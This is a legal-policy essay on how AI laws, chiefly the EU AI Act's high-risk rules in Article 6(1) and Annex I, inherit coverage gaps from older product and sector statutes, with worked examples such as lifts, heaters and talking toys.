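# Coverage gaps when AI rules borrow definitions from older statutes

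## How an AI law borrows a definition and where gaps open

Every AI law needs a scope provision, which sets out the systems it applies to. In the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, the main safety and rights requirements apply to "high-risk AI systems". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a comparable category, "high-impact AI". Both laws define these categories partly by referring to older statutes, on matters such as medical devices, lifts or drinking water. A term that gets its meaning this way is a borrowed definition. In the United States and the United Kingdom, rules on AI are mostly found in narrower statutes and regulators' existing powers, and these rules also borrow definitions.

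Borrowing a definition from an older statute saves work, but the AI law also takes on that definition's limits, which legislators usually set with something other than software in mind. A coverage gap opens when those limits exclude an AI system that poses the kind of risk the AI law targets.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into four parts: material (which things and conduct the law covers), personal (which people and firms), territorial and temporal. Borrowed definitions mostly cause trouble in the material and personal parts, because an AI law can usually set out where and when it applies in its own words.

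### What an AI law can borrow

A legislature can borrow a product category, a regulated activity, or a class of firms or sectors. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021), a general framework for the law of new technology, similarly distinguishes artifacts, activities and actors. Its examples, none of them about AI laws, show how each kind of category becomes outdated.

When an AI law borrows a product category, it covers AI built into whatever the older product law counts as, say, a toy. The category becomes outdated as the technology it describes changes. The US Audio Home Recording Act left out recordings saved to a computer's hard drive because its drafters did not expect people to play music on computers. MP3 players copy music to and from hard drives, so the Act did not cover them, and less than six years after it passed it no longer had any practical effect.

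The activity a law covers can be lending money, hiring staff or selling a weapon. US federal gun law requires a license to make or sell firearms commercially, but not to make one for personal use. That exception mattered little when making a working gun at home took money and skill, but it matters more now that anyone with a 3D printer can download the instructions.

A law can also cover only certain firms, such as banks or hospitals. Several US privacy statutes work this way. One restricts what "financial institutions" may do with financial information, and others restrict what libraries and bookstores may do with readers' records. Data aggregators collect the same sort of information from browsing and apps, but they belong to none of these classes, so the duties don't apply to them. An AI law that borrowed its list of firms from those statutes would have the same gap.

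A made-up clause, shorter than most real ones, shows the working parts:

> An AI system is high-risk if it controls a lift, within the meaning of section 2 of the Lifts Act 1995, that requires inspection by an approved body.

"An AI system" is the only term here that the AI law has to define itself, and it excludes lifts that run on old-fashioned relays. "Is high-risk" triggers duties set out elsewhere in the AI law, so the clause itself doesn't list what a lift maker must do. "If it controls" sets the required link between the software and the machine. Software that monitors the cable for wear and advises an engineer arguably controls nothing, so a court might have to decide whether the clause covers it.

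The words "within the meaning of section 2 of the Lifts Act 1995" replace the everyday meaning of "a lift" with a technical one borrowed from the older statute. Suppose section 2 defines a lift as a car that travels between floors along fixed rails. The reach of the new AI law then depends on the kind of lift the drafters had in mind in 1995.

To apply the last phrase, "that requires inspection by an approved body", a reader also needs a different part of the Lifts Act, and perhaps a regulation under that Act listing which lifts need inspection. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU legislation, calls this a serial reference (a reference to a provision that itself refers to a third) and tells drafters to avoid it. It also advises them to keep references to other acts to a minimum, so that people can understand an act without consulting others. AI laws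 often depart from this advice.

### Four ways a gap opens

The lift clause can fail in four ways, and the differences matter because each calls for a different repair.

1. The system lies outside the older category. A stair-climbing robot carries a patient from the ground floor to the third under software control. It could drop the patient just as a lift could, but it has no rails, so it is no lift. Sometimes a single word draws the line. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with an impairment that substantially "limits" a major life activity. As Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, recounts, the US Supreme Court read the present tense to exclude people with merely potential disabilities. Someone whose employer acted on a genetic test, years before any symptoms, therefore had at best a doubtful claim. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in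 2008.

2. The system is inside the category but below the older law's threshold. Suppose the Lifts Act requires inspection only for lifts that rise more than three metres. A lift in a private house is then a lift in every legal sense and still not high-risk. The disabilities statute has a threshold of this sort too, since its employment rules exempt employers with fewer than 15 staff. Thresholds often make sense for the older risk, where one badly maintained lift endangers one household. They fit software less well. If ten thousand home lifts run the same controller, one faulty update reaches all of them, and a threshold that measures machines one at a time does not register this.

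3. The system is inside, but the AI law sends it to sector law that has no AI requirements yet. Sector law is law for one kind of product or industry. Suppose the AI law leaves lifts in mines to the mining regulator, and that regulator has written nothing about AI. This gap is one of timing. The regulator can close it without anyone touching the AI law, or can leave it open for years. The EU made a transfer of this type in July 2026, when it moved machinery from the part of the AI Act's product list where the Act's own requirements apply to the part that leaves them to sector law. Whether such a move opens a gap depends on what the sector's rules require of AI at the time.

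4. The system is inside, but the authors of the older rule had a human in mind. Say the Lifts Act obliges the lift attendant to check the doors before the car moves. With AI in charge there is no attendant, so the duty falls on nobody, and no rule covers how the software judges whether a door is clear. Crootof and Ard give real cases from American road law, which requires that brakes be within the driver's reach and that truck drivers rest for ten hours a day. They treat these mainly as rules that reach too far, imposing costs on driverless vehicles for no benefit. But they add that the same body of rules may lack requirements for new risks, such as a badly designed handover between person and machine. A rule of this kind can be an obstacle and a gap at once.

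A gap that looks trivial when a law passes may grow, since firms can design products to fit it. A three-metre threshold, for example, gives a manufacturer a reason to sell a lift that rises 2.9 metres. Crootof and Ard use the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovation" for technology whose makers follow the text of a rule while avoiding its purpose. Their example is Aereo, a company that built a broadcasting system around a perceived loophole in US copyright law. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, so this strategy does not always work.

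### Outside the AI law is not outside the law

Other law still applies where an AI law leaves a gap. Crootof and Ard argue that tech-neutral background rules already govern every new technology, and that existing law can handle most new technologies most of the time. Bennett Moses retells how the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. The stair-climbing robot has no AI law of its own, but its seller still owes the buyer whatever the law of sales requires, and the manufacturer may owe compensation to a passenger the robot injures. Privacy law may apply if the robot records patients, and discrimination law may apply if a hospital uses it in a way that shuts out disabled patients.

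*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law are the best means of governing new technology, and that special statutes tend to entrench established firms and replace durable principles with brittle rules. On that view, everyone may be better off when a system falls outside an AI law.

The objection is right that a system can fall outside the AI law and still be regulated, but it does less to show that coverage gaps are harmless. Liability law works mostly after an injury, and the claimant has to find the cause and prove it. The high-risk duties in an AI law apply to every unit before sale. A robot maker who faces only the prospect of a lawsuit has an incentive to be careful, but nobody checks the work in advance. Some product laws also require checks before sale, so the effect of a gap depends on which other laws apply to the system and whether they provide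 the same protection.

Crootof and Ard distinguish legal gaps from underinclusion. A legal gap exists where it is unclear whether any law applies. A rule is underinclusive when it misses conduct it would have to reach to achieve its purpose, even if its application is clear. A coverage gap is a case of underinclusion, so one can identify it only relative to a purpose. Bennett Moses notes that most rules have several goals at once, and a rule can fit one of them well and another badly. The lift clause should cover the robot if its purpose is to prevent falls, but it need not if its purpose is to make sure that lift inspectors also look at software.

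The legislature may also have left the system out on purpose, for legitimate reasons such as leaving room for innovation or spending limited lawmaking time on more obvious dangers. The best evidence of intent is an express exclusion or an explanation in the law's preamble. Evidence of accident is more circumstantial. The technology did not exist, or was rare, when the older statute passed, and the legislature gave no reason for leaving it out of the AI law. Many cases are hard to classify because lawmakers probably knew the borrowed list was incomplete and used it anyway. The difference affects who may fix the gap. A court or regulator can complete the legislature's work by reading a term broadly to fill an accidental gap, but would overrule the legislature by doing the same to a deliberate exclusion.

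### Why legislators borrow

Lawmakers borrow definitions despite the gaps mainly because definitions of "artificial intelligence" are less precise, and lawyers value precision highly. Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Some of these come from binding principles. The EU's highest court requires that people can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", and American courts can strike down a statute that is too vague. Schuett finds that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" are vague and cover far too much, and that some also leave out dangerous systems. A definition based on achieving goals, for instance, would exclude a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it is bad at spotting pedestrians.

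Schuett recommends dropping the term "AI" and defining scope by the sources of risk: how a system works, what people use it for and what it can do. In Schuett's reading, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already does something close to this, treating "AI" as an "empty shell" and setting its scope mainly through lists of techniques and high-risk uses. Borrowing a definition from an older statute is a quicker way to do the same thing. The definition of "lift" in the Lifts Act has been in use for decades, so courts have probably ruled on the hard cases and manufacturers know whether it covers their products. Such a definition is precise and practicable but weak on flexibility. Schuett has the same doubt about lists of applications in general, because new applications will almost certainly appear.

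Bennett Moses explains why drafters have to trade off a rule's clarity against its fit with its purpose. A council might ban vehicles from a park to keep it quiet. The ban would stop a silent, harmless "bubble car" and might miss a noisy "hover car" that flies over the grass. The council could instead prohibit noise that disturbs other visitors. That would fit the purpose better, but every visitor and warden would then have to judge what counts as disturbing. A legislature that borrows a definition has mostly chosen clarity.

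Legislators also borrow a definition to get the regulator that already oversees that category. Lift inspectors already have offices, test procedures and the power to enter buildings, and a new AI authority would need years to acquire these. This helps less when the existing regulator lacks the relevant expertise. Crootof and Ard give the example of the US road-safety agency, whose staff know a great deal about road safety, which does not make them experts on robots.

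A related motive is to spare firms from meeting two sets of rules for one product, which the EU gave as a reason for the machinery transfer. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, quotes the recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble) in which the EU legislature explains the move by the "specific nature of machinery" and the need to simplify. Machinery is therefore a clear example of a deliberate exclusion.

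Legislators also borrow definitions for political reasons. Crootof and Ard observe that many laws are narrow because a majority would pass only a narrow text, and Bennett Moses notes that compromise comes with having many rule-makers. Legislators have already agreed on the categories in older statutes, so adopting one lets a coalition agree on an AI law without reopening the question of what a medical device or a bank is.

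Some gaps would have opened whatever the drafters did. Bennett Moses draws on the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Friedrich Waismann to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in legal language. Hart's kind comes from words with unclear boundaries, as when people disagree about whether a bicycle is a "vehicle". A careful drafter can reduce it by naming the doubtful cases. Waismann's kind comes from changes in the world that nobody foresaw, so no drafter can remove it. Borrowing a definition does nothing about Waismann's kind and gives up some of the chance to deal with Hart's. People drafting an AI law can consider stair-climbing robots, which already exist. If they adopt the 1995 definition without reading it, they rely on a list of doubtful cases that someone else drew up before such robots existed.

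### When the older statute changes

Legislatures amend older statutes, and the type of reference determines whether those amendments change a borrowed definition. A static reference uses the older text as it stood when the borrowing law passed, while a dynamic reference includes later amendments.

According to the *Joint Practical Guide*, a reference from one EU act to another is dynamic by default, meaning that it refers to the other act as amended unless the drafters provide otherwise. If a new act replaces the old one, the reference moves to the new act. If the legislature repeals the old act without replacing it, courts and officials have to fill the gap by interpretation. The guide warns that under this system the content of a provision "is not predetermined", and tells drafters to consider the effects of future amendments before referring to another act.

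American courts approach the question differently. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had financed a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, and local farmers and fishermen sued the corporation in Washington over pollution from the plant. The corporation relied on a 1945 statute that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. That immunity was close to absolute in 1945, but a 1976 statute allowed suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities. The Court had to decide whether the 1945 statute granted the immunity foreign governments had in 1945 or the narrower immunity they had after 1976.

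The Court held, by seven votes to one, that the 1945 law followed the new immunity rule. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the wording and partly on a rule of thumb called the reference canon. Under the canon, a statute that refers to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it stands whenever the question arises, while a statute that refers to another by title or section number adopts that text as it stood when the referring statute was enacted. Foreign sovereign immunity was a general subject, so the reference included later changes in the law. Justice Breyer, dissenting, put more weight on the purposes of the 1945 law and thought that exposing these organisations to commercial suits would hamper their work. The canon is a presumption, and Congress can override it with a few words.

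Under these rules, the meaning of the lift clause depends on the jurisdiction. Because the clause names a section of a named Act, an American court would presume that it adopts the 1995 definition as it stood when the AI law passed. In an EU act, the same clause would incorporate every later amendment. If the legislature later redefined "lift" to include stair-climbing robots, the AI law would cover them under the EU reading, but under the American reading they would stay outside it until someone amended the AI law as well. If the legislature instead raised the inspection threshold from three metres to six to spare homeowners a fee, the EU reading would remove thousands of AI-controlled lifts from the AI law, even though legislators may never have discussed AI. The American reading would keep them in. Neither kind of reference is safer in general, because the better choice depends on how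 the older law changes.

Some US states restrict that choice when the older law is federal. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), quoted in *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013), the California Supreme Court called it "perfectly valid" to adopt existing federal law by reference, but said that adopting future federal law is generally an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power. The worry is that Congress would be writing state law without a vote by state legislators. The South Dakota Supreme Court repeated the rule in 1970, in a case about a state drug law that used this definition: "'federal act' designates the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and all amendments". The words "and all amendments" make such a clause vulnerable, at least if they cover amendments that Congress has yet to pass.

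Freezing the reference has a drawback too, which one judge described in *State v. Gill*, an Ohio case on the misuse of food stamps. The majority treated the state's reference to federal food-stamp law as fixed and left it to the legislature to re-adopt the federal text after each change. The judge objected that Congress had amended the law several times since, and that the state legislature had never considered a bill to catch up. Ohio could therefore punish conduct that federal law allows, or allow conduct that federal law prohibits.

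Other states are less strict. In *Diversified Investment Partnership v. DSHS*, the Washington Supreme Court reversed a ruling that a state statute had unlawfully delegated legislative power to the federal government. In 2023, a Minnesota appeals court upheld the state's adoption of California's car-emission standards, partly because major future changes by California would not carry over automatically, according to Mealey's in *Minn. Panel* (2023). Weldemariam (2026), in *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective*, finds that limits on delegating legislative power have become largely symbolic at the federal level, while some states still enforce them. A state legislature that wants its AI law to follow a federal definition, such as that of a medical device, therefore has to check its own constitution first. In a strict state, it may have to adopt the current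 text and amend its law each time Congress changes the definition.

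## EU product rules that count only products needing outside checks

For AI inside physical products, the EU AI Act takes its scope almost entirely from older product-safety laws. Article 6(1) classes an AI system as high-risk if it meets three conditions:

1. One of the laws on the Act's Annex I list covers the product.
2. The AI system is that product, or is a safety component of it.
3. The law that covers the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale.

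If a system fails any of the three conditions, Article 6(1) puts no duties on its maker. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and provide for human oversight and cybersecurity. For products, these duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, largely because the technical standards behind them are late. A separate rule, Article 6(2), makes certain uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, high-risk in any product.

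The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest reading of the three conditions so far. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines won't be binding even when final. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not done so by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the latest news on the Act without mentioning adoption.

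### A closed list of laws

Annex I of the AI Act lists laws, so it includes a product only if one of those laws covers it. Section A contains the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, boats, medical devices and a few other products. High-risk AI in those products has to meet the Act's own requirements. Section B contains the laws on cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. For those products, the requirements have to come through sector law.

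The Commission reads the list of product laws in Annex I as exhaustive. In its view, the AI Act "does not in itself extend the scope" of those laws to anything they did not already cover. A dangerous AI product that no listed law covers therefore cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1). The legislature can change this by adding a law to Annex I or widening one already there. Widening works because references between EU acts include later amendments by default.

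Annex I omits the Low Voltage Directive, the EU's safety law for most mains-powered equipment. An electric home heater with an AI controller therefore doesn't meet the Annex I condition unless it contains a radio. Adding a Wi-Fi chip brings the heater under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is listed in Section A, even though the chip doesn't affect the risk of fire.

The same three conditions apply to consumer products and to software sold separately from the product. An update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk if it meets all three.

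### What counts as a safety component

The AI Act has its own definition of a safety component, in Article 3(14): a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Several of the listed product laws also define the term, but the Commission's position is that those definitions are irrelevant to Article 6(1), because a single definition gives the same answer in every sector. For example, the Lifts Directive lists safety components for lifts, but whether a part is on that list does not decide its status under the AI Act.

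The safety-function test depends on an AI system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states in instructions, technical documents and sales material. A system passes if that purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. For example, the Commission counts a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person in the robot's work area, and software that monitors safety-related parts for wear. The cable-monitoring software would therefore be a safety component in the EU, although the invented lift clause left its status in doubt because the software only advises an engineer.

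The failure test applies whatever the maker intended. The Commission judges it from the system's design and the ways it can go wrong, including false alarms, missed detections, slow responses and gradual loss of accuracy. The failure must pose a more than theoretical danger to health, safety or property. Financial loss, inconvenience and damage to reputation don't count. Without this test, a maker could avoid the rules by describing a product as a convenience in all its documents. A lane-keeping system sold as a comfort feature is still a safety component, because a wrong turn of the wheel could cause a crash.

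In July 2026 the European Union amended this part of the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The legislature considered the old definition unclear and thought it risked making too many systems high-risk. The new Article 3(14) keeps both tests and specifies that the first depends on the intended purpose. Its wording is almost the same as in the Commission's draft guidelines. Negotiators had settled the amendments twelve days before the draft came out, so the two texts probably share an origin. The draft still quotes the old definition, which the final guidelines will have to replace.

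Two new paragraphs in Article 6 further define which AI systems count as safety components. Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, a system is a safety component, whatever people use it for, if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Paragraph 1b removes much of the exemption in 1a, so the practical change is modest. Makers mainly gain a binding text to rely on where they previously had only guidance.

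Article 3(14) mentions danger to property, but paragraph 1b doesn't. Suppose an AI system that adjusts a boiler's water pressure for comfort can fail in a way that floods the house but hurts nobody. It seems to meet the definition in Article 3(14). Its maker could still argue that 1a excludes it as a comfort feature and that 1b, which concerns only health and safety, does not bring it back. The text equally supports the opposing argument, that a system able to flood a house isn't limited to "non-safety related aspects", so 1a doesn't exclude it.

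### The modules behind the outside check

Whether a product needs a third-party conformity assessment depends on a scheme that EU legislators set up in 2008, long before they were thinking about AI. Decision 768/2008/EC contains standard procedures, called modules, that manufacturers use to show that a product meets the law, and legislators choose among them when they write a product law. Third-party assessments are done by "notified bodies", private testing and certification firms that national authorities have approved.

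- Module A: the maker checks its own design and production. Variants A1 and A2 add supervised tests of the finished product.
- Module B: a notified body examines the design. A production module always follows.
- Module C: the maker itself ensures that production matches the design approved under Module B. Variants C1 and C2 add supervised tests.
- Modules D, E and F: a notified body approves the quality system for production (D) or for final inspection (E), or verifies the products themselves (F).
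- Module G: a notified body checks each unit individually.
- Module H: a notified body approves the maker's whole quality system, including design. Variant H1 adds an examination of the design itself.

The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on product rules, advises legislators to choose a module that suits the product's risk, the complexity of its design and how firms manufacture it. It reserves Module A for simple, low-risk products. Legislators have broadly followed this advice. Every procedure open to the maker of a gas appliance involves a notified body, because gas can explode or poison people. Makers of personal protective equipment assess products in the lowest category themselves, but the higher categories need a type examination.

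In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) of Germany's national accreditation body matched every product category in Section A to the conformity assessment modules its maker may use. They note that most of the product laws are older than the AI Act and that their drafters mostly did not consider AI components. Under Article 6(1), the module that a legislature chose because of gas pressure or electric shock now also decides whether a maker must, for example, check its training data.

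Suppose three room heaters use the same AI controller, and a fault could start a fire in any of them. The gas model must be assessed by a notified body, so its controller is high-risk. The electric model with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and the Radio Equipment Directive lets makers assess safety themselves, so its controller is not high-risk. The electric model without Wi-Fi fails the Annex I condition, so its controller is not high-risk either.

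It is not fully clear which procedures require an outside check. Modules A1 and A2 let an accredited body inside the maker's company supervise the tests, so Jacobs and colleagues treat them as not requiring a third party. But the law on recreational boats forbids in-house bodies, as they note in their appendix. A boat that goes through A1 therefore seems to need an outside body, which would make a safety-related AI system on board high-risk. The Commission's draft mentions the in-house option but does not settle whether an in-house body counts as a third party.

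Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment no longer counts if the law requires it "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". This affects products covered by the Radio Equipment Directive, which sets requirements on use of the radio spectrum as well as on safety. A maker may assess its own product against the spectrum requirements only if it applies certain technical standards, and otherwise needs a notified body. A connected appliance could therefore have met the outside-check condition because of radio interference. Paragraph 1c also excludes products that need an outside check only to protect users' privacy, even though the AI Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights. The Commission's May draft would have excluded fewer assessments, since it set aside only interests that go beyond "health, safety and fundamental rights".

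### When the maker may opt out of the check

Some product laws let a maker use Module A only if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A toy maker, for example, can check its own product if it applies the standards, but otherwise must go to a notified body. The wording of Article 6(1) leaves it unclear whether a toy "is required" to undergo a third-party assessment when its maker can avoid one by applying the standards.

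Read literally, the rule does not cover a toy that its maker can lawfully sell without an outside check by a notified body. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that many businesses had assumed this. The Commission disagrees. It calls "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" the decisive factor and holds that mandatory standards provide that scrutiny as much as a notified body does. In support, it cites the EU's 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, whose preamble states that a maker's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification as a high-risk AI system".

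Jacobs and colleagues reach the same result with a better argument. Article 43(3) of the AI Act lets the maker of a product containing high-risk AI use the self-assessment option if it also applies standards covering the Act's requirements. If using that option ended high-risk status, the provision would never apply. They conclude that, for classification, the test is whether the law would require an outside check if the maker had applied no standards. Their argument rests on the Act's operative text, whereas the phrase "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" does not appear in Article 6(1).

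The July amendments strengthen the case that a product can be high-risk even when its maker assesses it alone. Article 43(3) now provides that high-risk classification "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure", and that makers need not hire a notified body merely because their product includes high-risk AI. These provisions would not make sense otherwise. The legislature left the words "is required to undergo" in place, so a maker could still try the literal reading in court, but would probably lose.

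High-risk status therefore doesn't in itself require an outside check, but for now makers of high-risk products can't easily avoid one. To assess its own product, a maker needs harmonised standards for the AI Act's requirements, or substitute specifications that the Commission may adopt. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated note *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If the other standards are still missing in August 2028, toy makers with high-risk AI will have to use notified bodies.

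### Five products

The Commission's draft discusses four of the products below. The talking toy, a soft toy with a language model inside, is not among its examples.

| Product | Annex I law | Safety component? | Outside check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected thermostat that learns a household's comfort settings | Radio Equipment Directive | No. A fault means discomfort or a higher bill | Not for safety. Article 6(1c) disregards any check for spectrum reasons | Not high-risk. The safety-component condition decides |
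| AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance | Gas Appliances Regulation | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes, on every route | High-risk if the design allows such a fault. The safety-component condition decides |
| AI that times lift doors and detects obstacles | Lifts Directive | Yes. A fault could injure a passenger | Yes, on every route | High-risk. The safety-component condition decides, with little doubt |
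| Toy that recommends music | Toy safety law | No. A bad song hurts nobody | No need to decide | Not high-risk. The safety-component condition decides |
| Talking toy whose risk lies in what it says | Toy safety law | Uncertain | Probably | Unresolved. The safety-component condition decides |

The same combustion optimiser could meet the safety-component condition in one appliance and fail it in another, depending on how the appliance is engineered. If an independent cut-off shuts the burner down before carbon monoxide can build up, a fault in the optimiser may only waste gas, and the AI system would then fail the condition.

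The thermostat in the table is an easy case, but a thermostat that matters for safety is harder. The Commission's draft accepts that a thermostat is a safety component if its failure would cause more than discomfort, and says the same may be true of smart door locks and child locks on appliances. The draft goes no further. If the Radio Equipment Directive is the only listed law covering a smart lock, its maker can assess its safety itself, without even having to apply standards. A lock that fails to open during a fire would therefore not meet the outside-check condition, however dangerous the fault. The same applies to a thermostat whose failure leaves a frail person without heat in January. This coverage gap follows from the Commission's own reading of the directive. The record contains no sign that legislators meant to exempt safety-critical home devices, and they chose a light procedure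 for radio equipment years before they wrote Article 6(1).

### The talking toy

A talking toy is plainly a toy. Nobody will market its language model as a safety device, but the model is still a safety component if its failure endangers health. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions. It also counts serious mental harm as harm to health, and gives the example of psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry on ordinary activities. A toy that tells a four-year-old how to light a match has produced an incorrect output that could end in a burn, so on the Commission's reading its model is a safety component.

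The Commission's examples of endangerment involve a machine that enters an unsafe state or blocks a protective response, such as a lift door that closes on someone. The toy doesn't fit these examples well because it stays intact while it talks, and any injury comes from what the child then does. A court might not exclude it for that second reason, since a warning system that gives false reassurance also causes harm through what people do next.

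The other difficulty seems harder to solve, because a talking toy could do some of its harm while working as designed. For example, a child may grow so attached to it that she stops playing with other children. Article 3(14) covers components that protect people and components that endanger people when they fail or malfunction, but not components that harm people while working as designed.

A regulator could avoid both problems by treating the AI as the toy itself. Under the Commission's test, the system must be sold independently, have its own intended purpose and fall directly under a listed law. A toy that only talks comes fairly close to meeting this test, and if it qualifies, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether the AI is a safety component. However, the preamble of the Toy Safety Regulation weighs against this reading because it mentions only toys "with AI systems as safety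 components".

The outside-check condition is less of an obstacle. Toy makers can assess their own products only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, and the established toy standards deal with matters such as small parts, flammability and chemicals. If no standard covers what a toy may say to a child, the maker has to go to a notified body, and the condition is met even on the literal reading. If a standard for speech is introduced, whether makers that follow it meet the condition will depend on the dispute over opting out.

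A toy that infers a child's mood from her voice might also be high-risk by the other route, because Article 6(2) covers emotion recognition.

Toy safety law covers the toy however it is classified, and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products where more specific rules do not. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to systems at every risk level, and one of them bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Makers must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Jacobs and colleagues add that passing a conformity assessment does not protect a maker against product liability claims. But the maker of a toy outside Article 6(1) would not have the duties aimed specifically at the AI, such as testing for accuracy, keeping logs, and monitoring the system's behavior after sale.

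### For and against the filter

The case for counting only products that need outside checks is proportionality. Most AI in household goods adjusts a temperature or picks a washing programme, and applying all the high-risk duties to each would cost a lot and prevent very little. The Commission describes the aim as covering AI that affects the safety of regulated products while sparing low-risk ones. The module is also a convenient measure because legislators have already judged how dangerous each kind of product is, and makers can look up their product's module before designing anything. From its 2020 white paper onwards, the Commission also wanted to spare firms two separate assessments of one product.

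Jacobs and colleagues object that the conformity assessment module reflects the product's risk without the AI. Adding AI can make a previously harmless product riskier, and Article 6(1) does not account for the change. Recital 64 of the AI Act acknowledges that products containing AI may present risks that sector law does not address, yet Article 6(1) relies on sector law to separate risky products from safe ones. The association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies raised this problem with the first draft in 2021. Its members sell third-party assessments and would gain from a wider rule, but this does not affect the merits of the objection.

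How well the filter tracks risk depends on what the AI does in the product. Where software replaces an older controller, the assessment module remains a decent guide, because a learning thermostat can do roughly as much harm at worst as an ordinary one. But the older risk judgement doesn't account for abilities that AI newly gives a product, such as conversation. The filter also copies exceptions that sector laws made for their own reasons. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside checks even in the higher risk classes, and Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend the AI Act to inherit that exception.

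They also criticised the quality of the checks. Several modules examine a product without auditing the organisation behind it, which suits a pressure vessel better than software that changes after sale. The Commission's proposal for the July amendments would have added an audit of the maker's quality system but dropped the examination of the AI system's technical documentation, and they warned against replacing one with the other. The adopted text requires both, but this helps only with systems in products that already need outside checks.

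The most direct fix is to amend the sector laws so that AI safety components always need an outside check. The Machinery Regulation already does this for machine-learning components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and medical device law has similar rules. Jacobs and colleagues found nothing comparable in most of the other Section A laws, and the AI Act has no fallback for products that those laws don't require to have outside checks.

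## Products the EU AI Act leaves to sector law

An AI system can count as high-risk under Article 6(1) and still be exempt from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This happens when the product is covered by a law listed in Section B of Annex I. For those products, AI requirements have to come through sector law.

Section B started in 2024 with eight laws. Two cover cars and other motor vehicles, and the others cover motorcycles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, the rail system, aviation security and civil aviation (only drones and their parts). The machinery law became the ninth in July 2026. Many of these products already need a public authority's approval before sale, and the legislature did not want the AI Act to disturb that. According to the preamble, AI requirements for aviation should suit the sector's technical specifics without interfering with its existing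 approval and enforcement bodies.

### What still applies under Article 2(2)

Under Article 2(2), as amended in July 2026, the "only" provisions that apply to a high-risk system in a Section B product are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which amend the sector laws and contain transitional and review rules. Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trial schemes), also apply, but only to the extent that the sector law has already taken over the high-risk requirements. The high-risk label therefore has almost no consequences for the maker. It matters mainly to the Commission, because it identifies the systems that future sector rules must address.

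Read literally, the word "only" in Article 2(2) also excludes parts of the Act that don't depend on high-risk status, such as the prohibitions and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Suppose a warehouse robot has a voice assistant that takes orders from staff. If the assistant does nothing else, it isn't high-risk, so Article 2(2) doesn't cover it and the disclosure duty applies. If the same AI system also decides when the robot stops for a person, it may become high-risk, and the disclosure duty no longer seems to apply. Legislators can hardly have wanted the riskier system to have fewer duties. In recital 27 of the July regulation, they wrote more cautiously that these systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, but Article 2(2) has no such qualification.

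Article 60a lets member states allow makers to test high-risk Section B products in real conditions against the AI Act's requirements, even though those requirements do not yet apply to the products. The state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission, and the maker must agree a testing plan with the authority. The tests can still be useful because the requirements are supposed to apply eventually.

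### Requirements the Commission must "take into account"

Articles 102 to 109 are meant to bring the AI Act's core technical requirements for high-risk systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, into sector law. Each article adds nearly the same sentence to one of the original eight laws. Under that sentence, when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, the Section 2 requirements "shall be taken into account".

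This formula binds the Commission, not the makers, and only when the Commission adopts a rule. It sets no deadline for adopting one. The Commission need only take a requirement into account, which leaves it room to weaken the requirement or, with reasons, leave it out. The formula also doesn't cover the maker's quality management system, monitoring of products after sale or reporting of serious incidents, because those duties are elsewhere in the AI Act.

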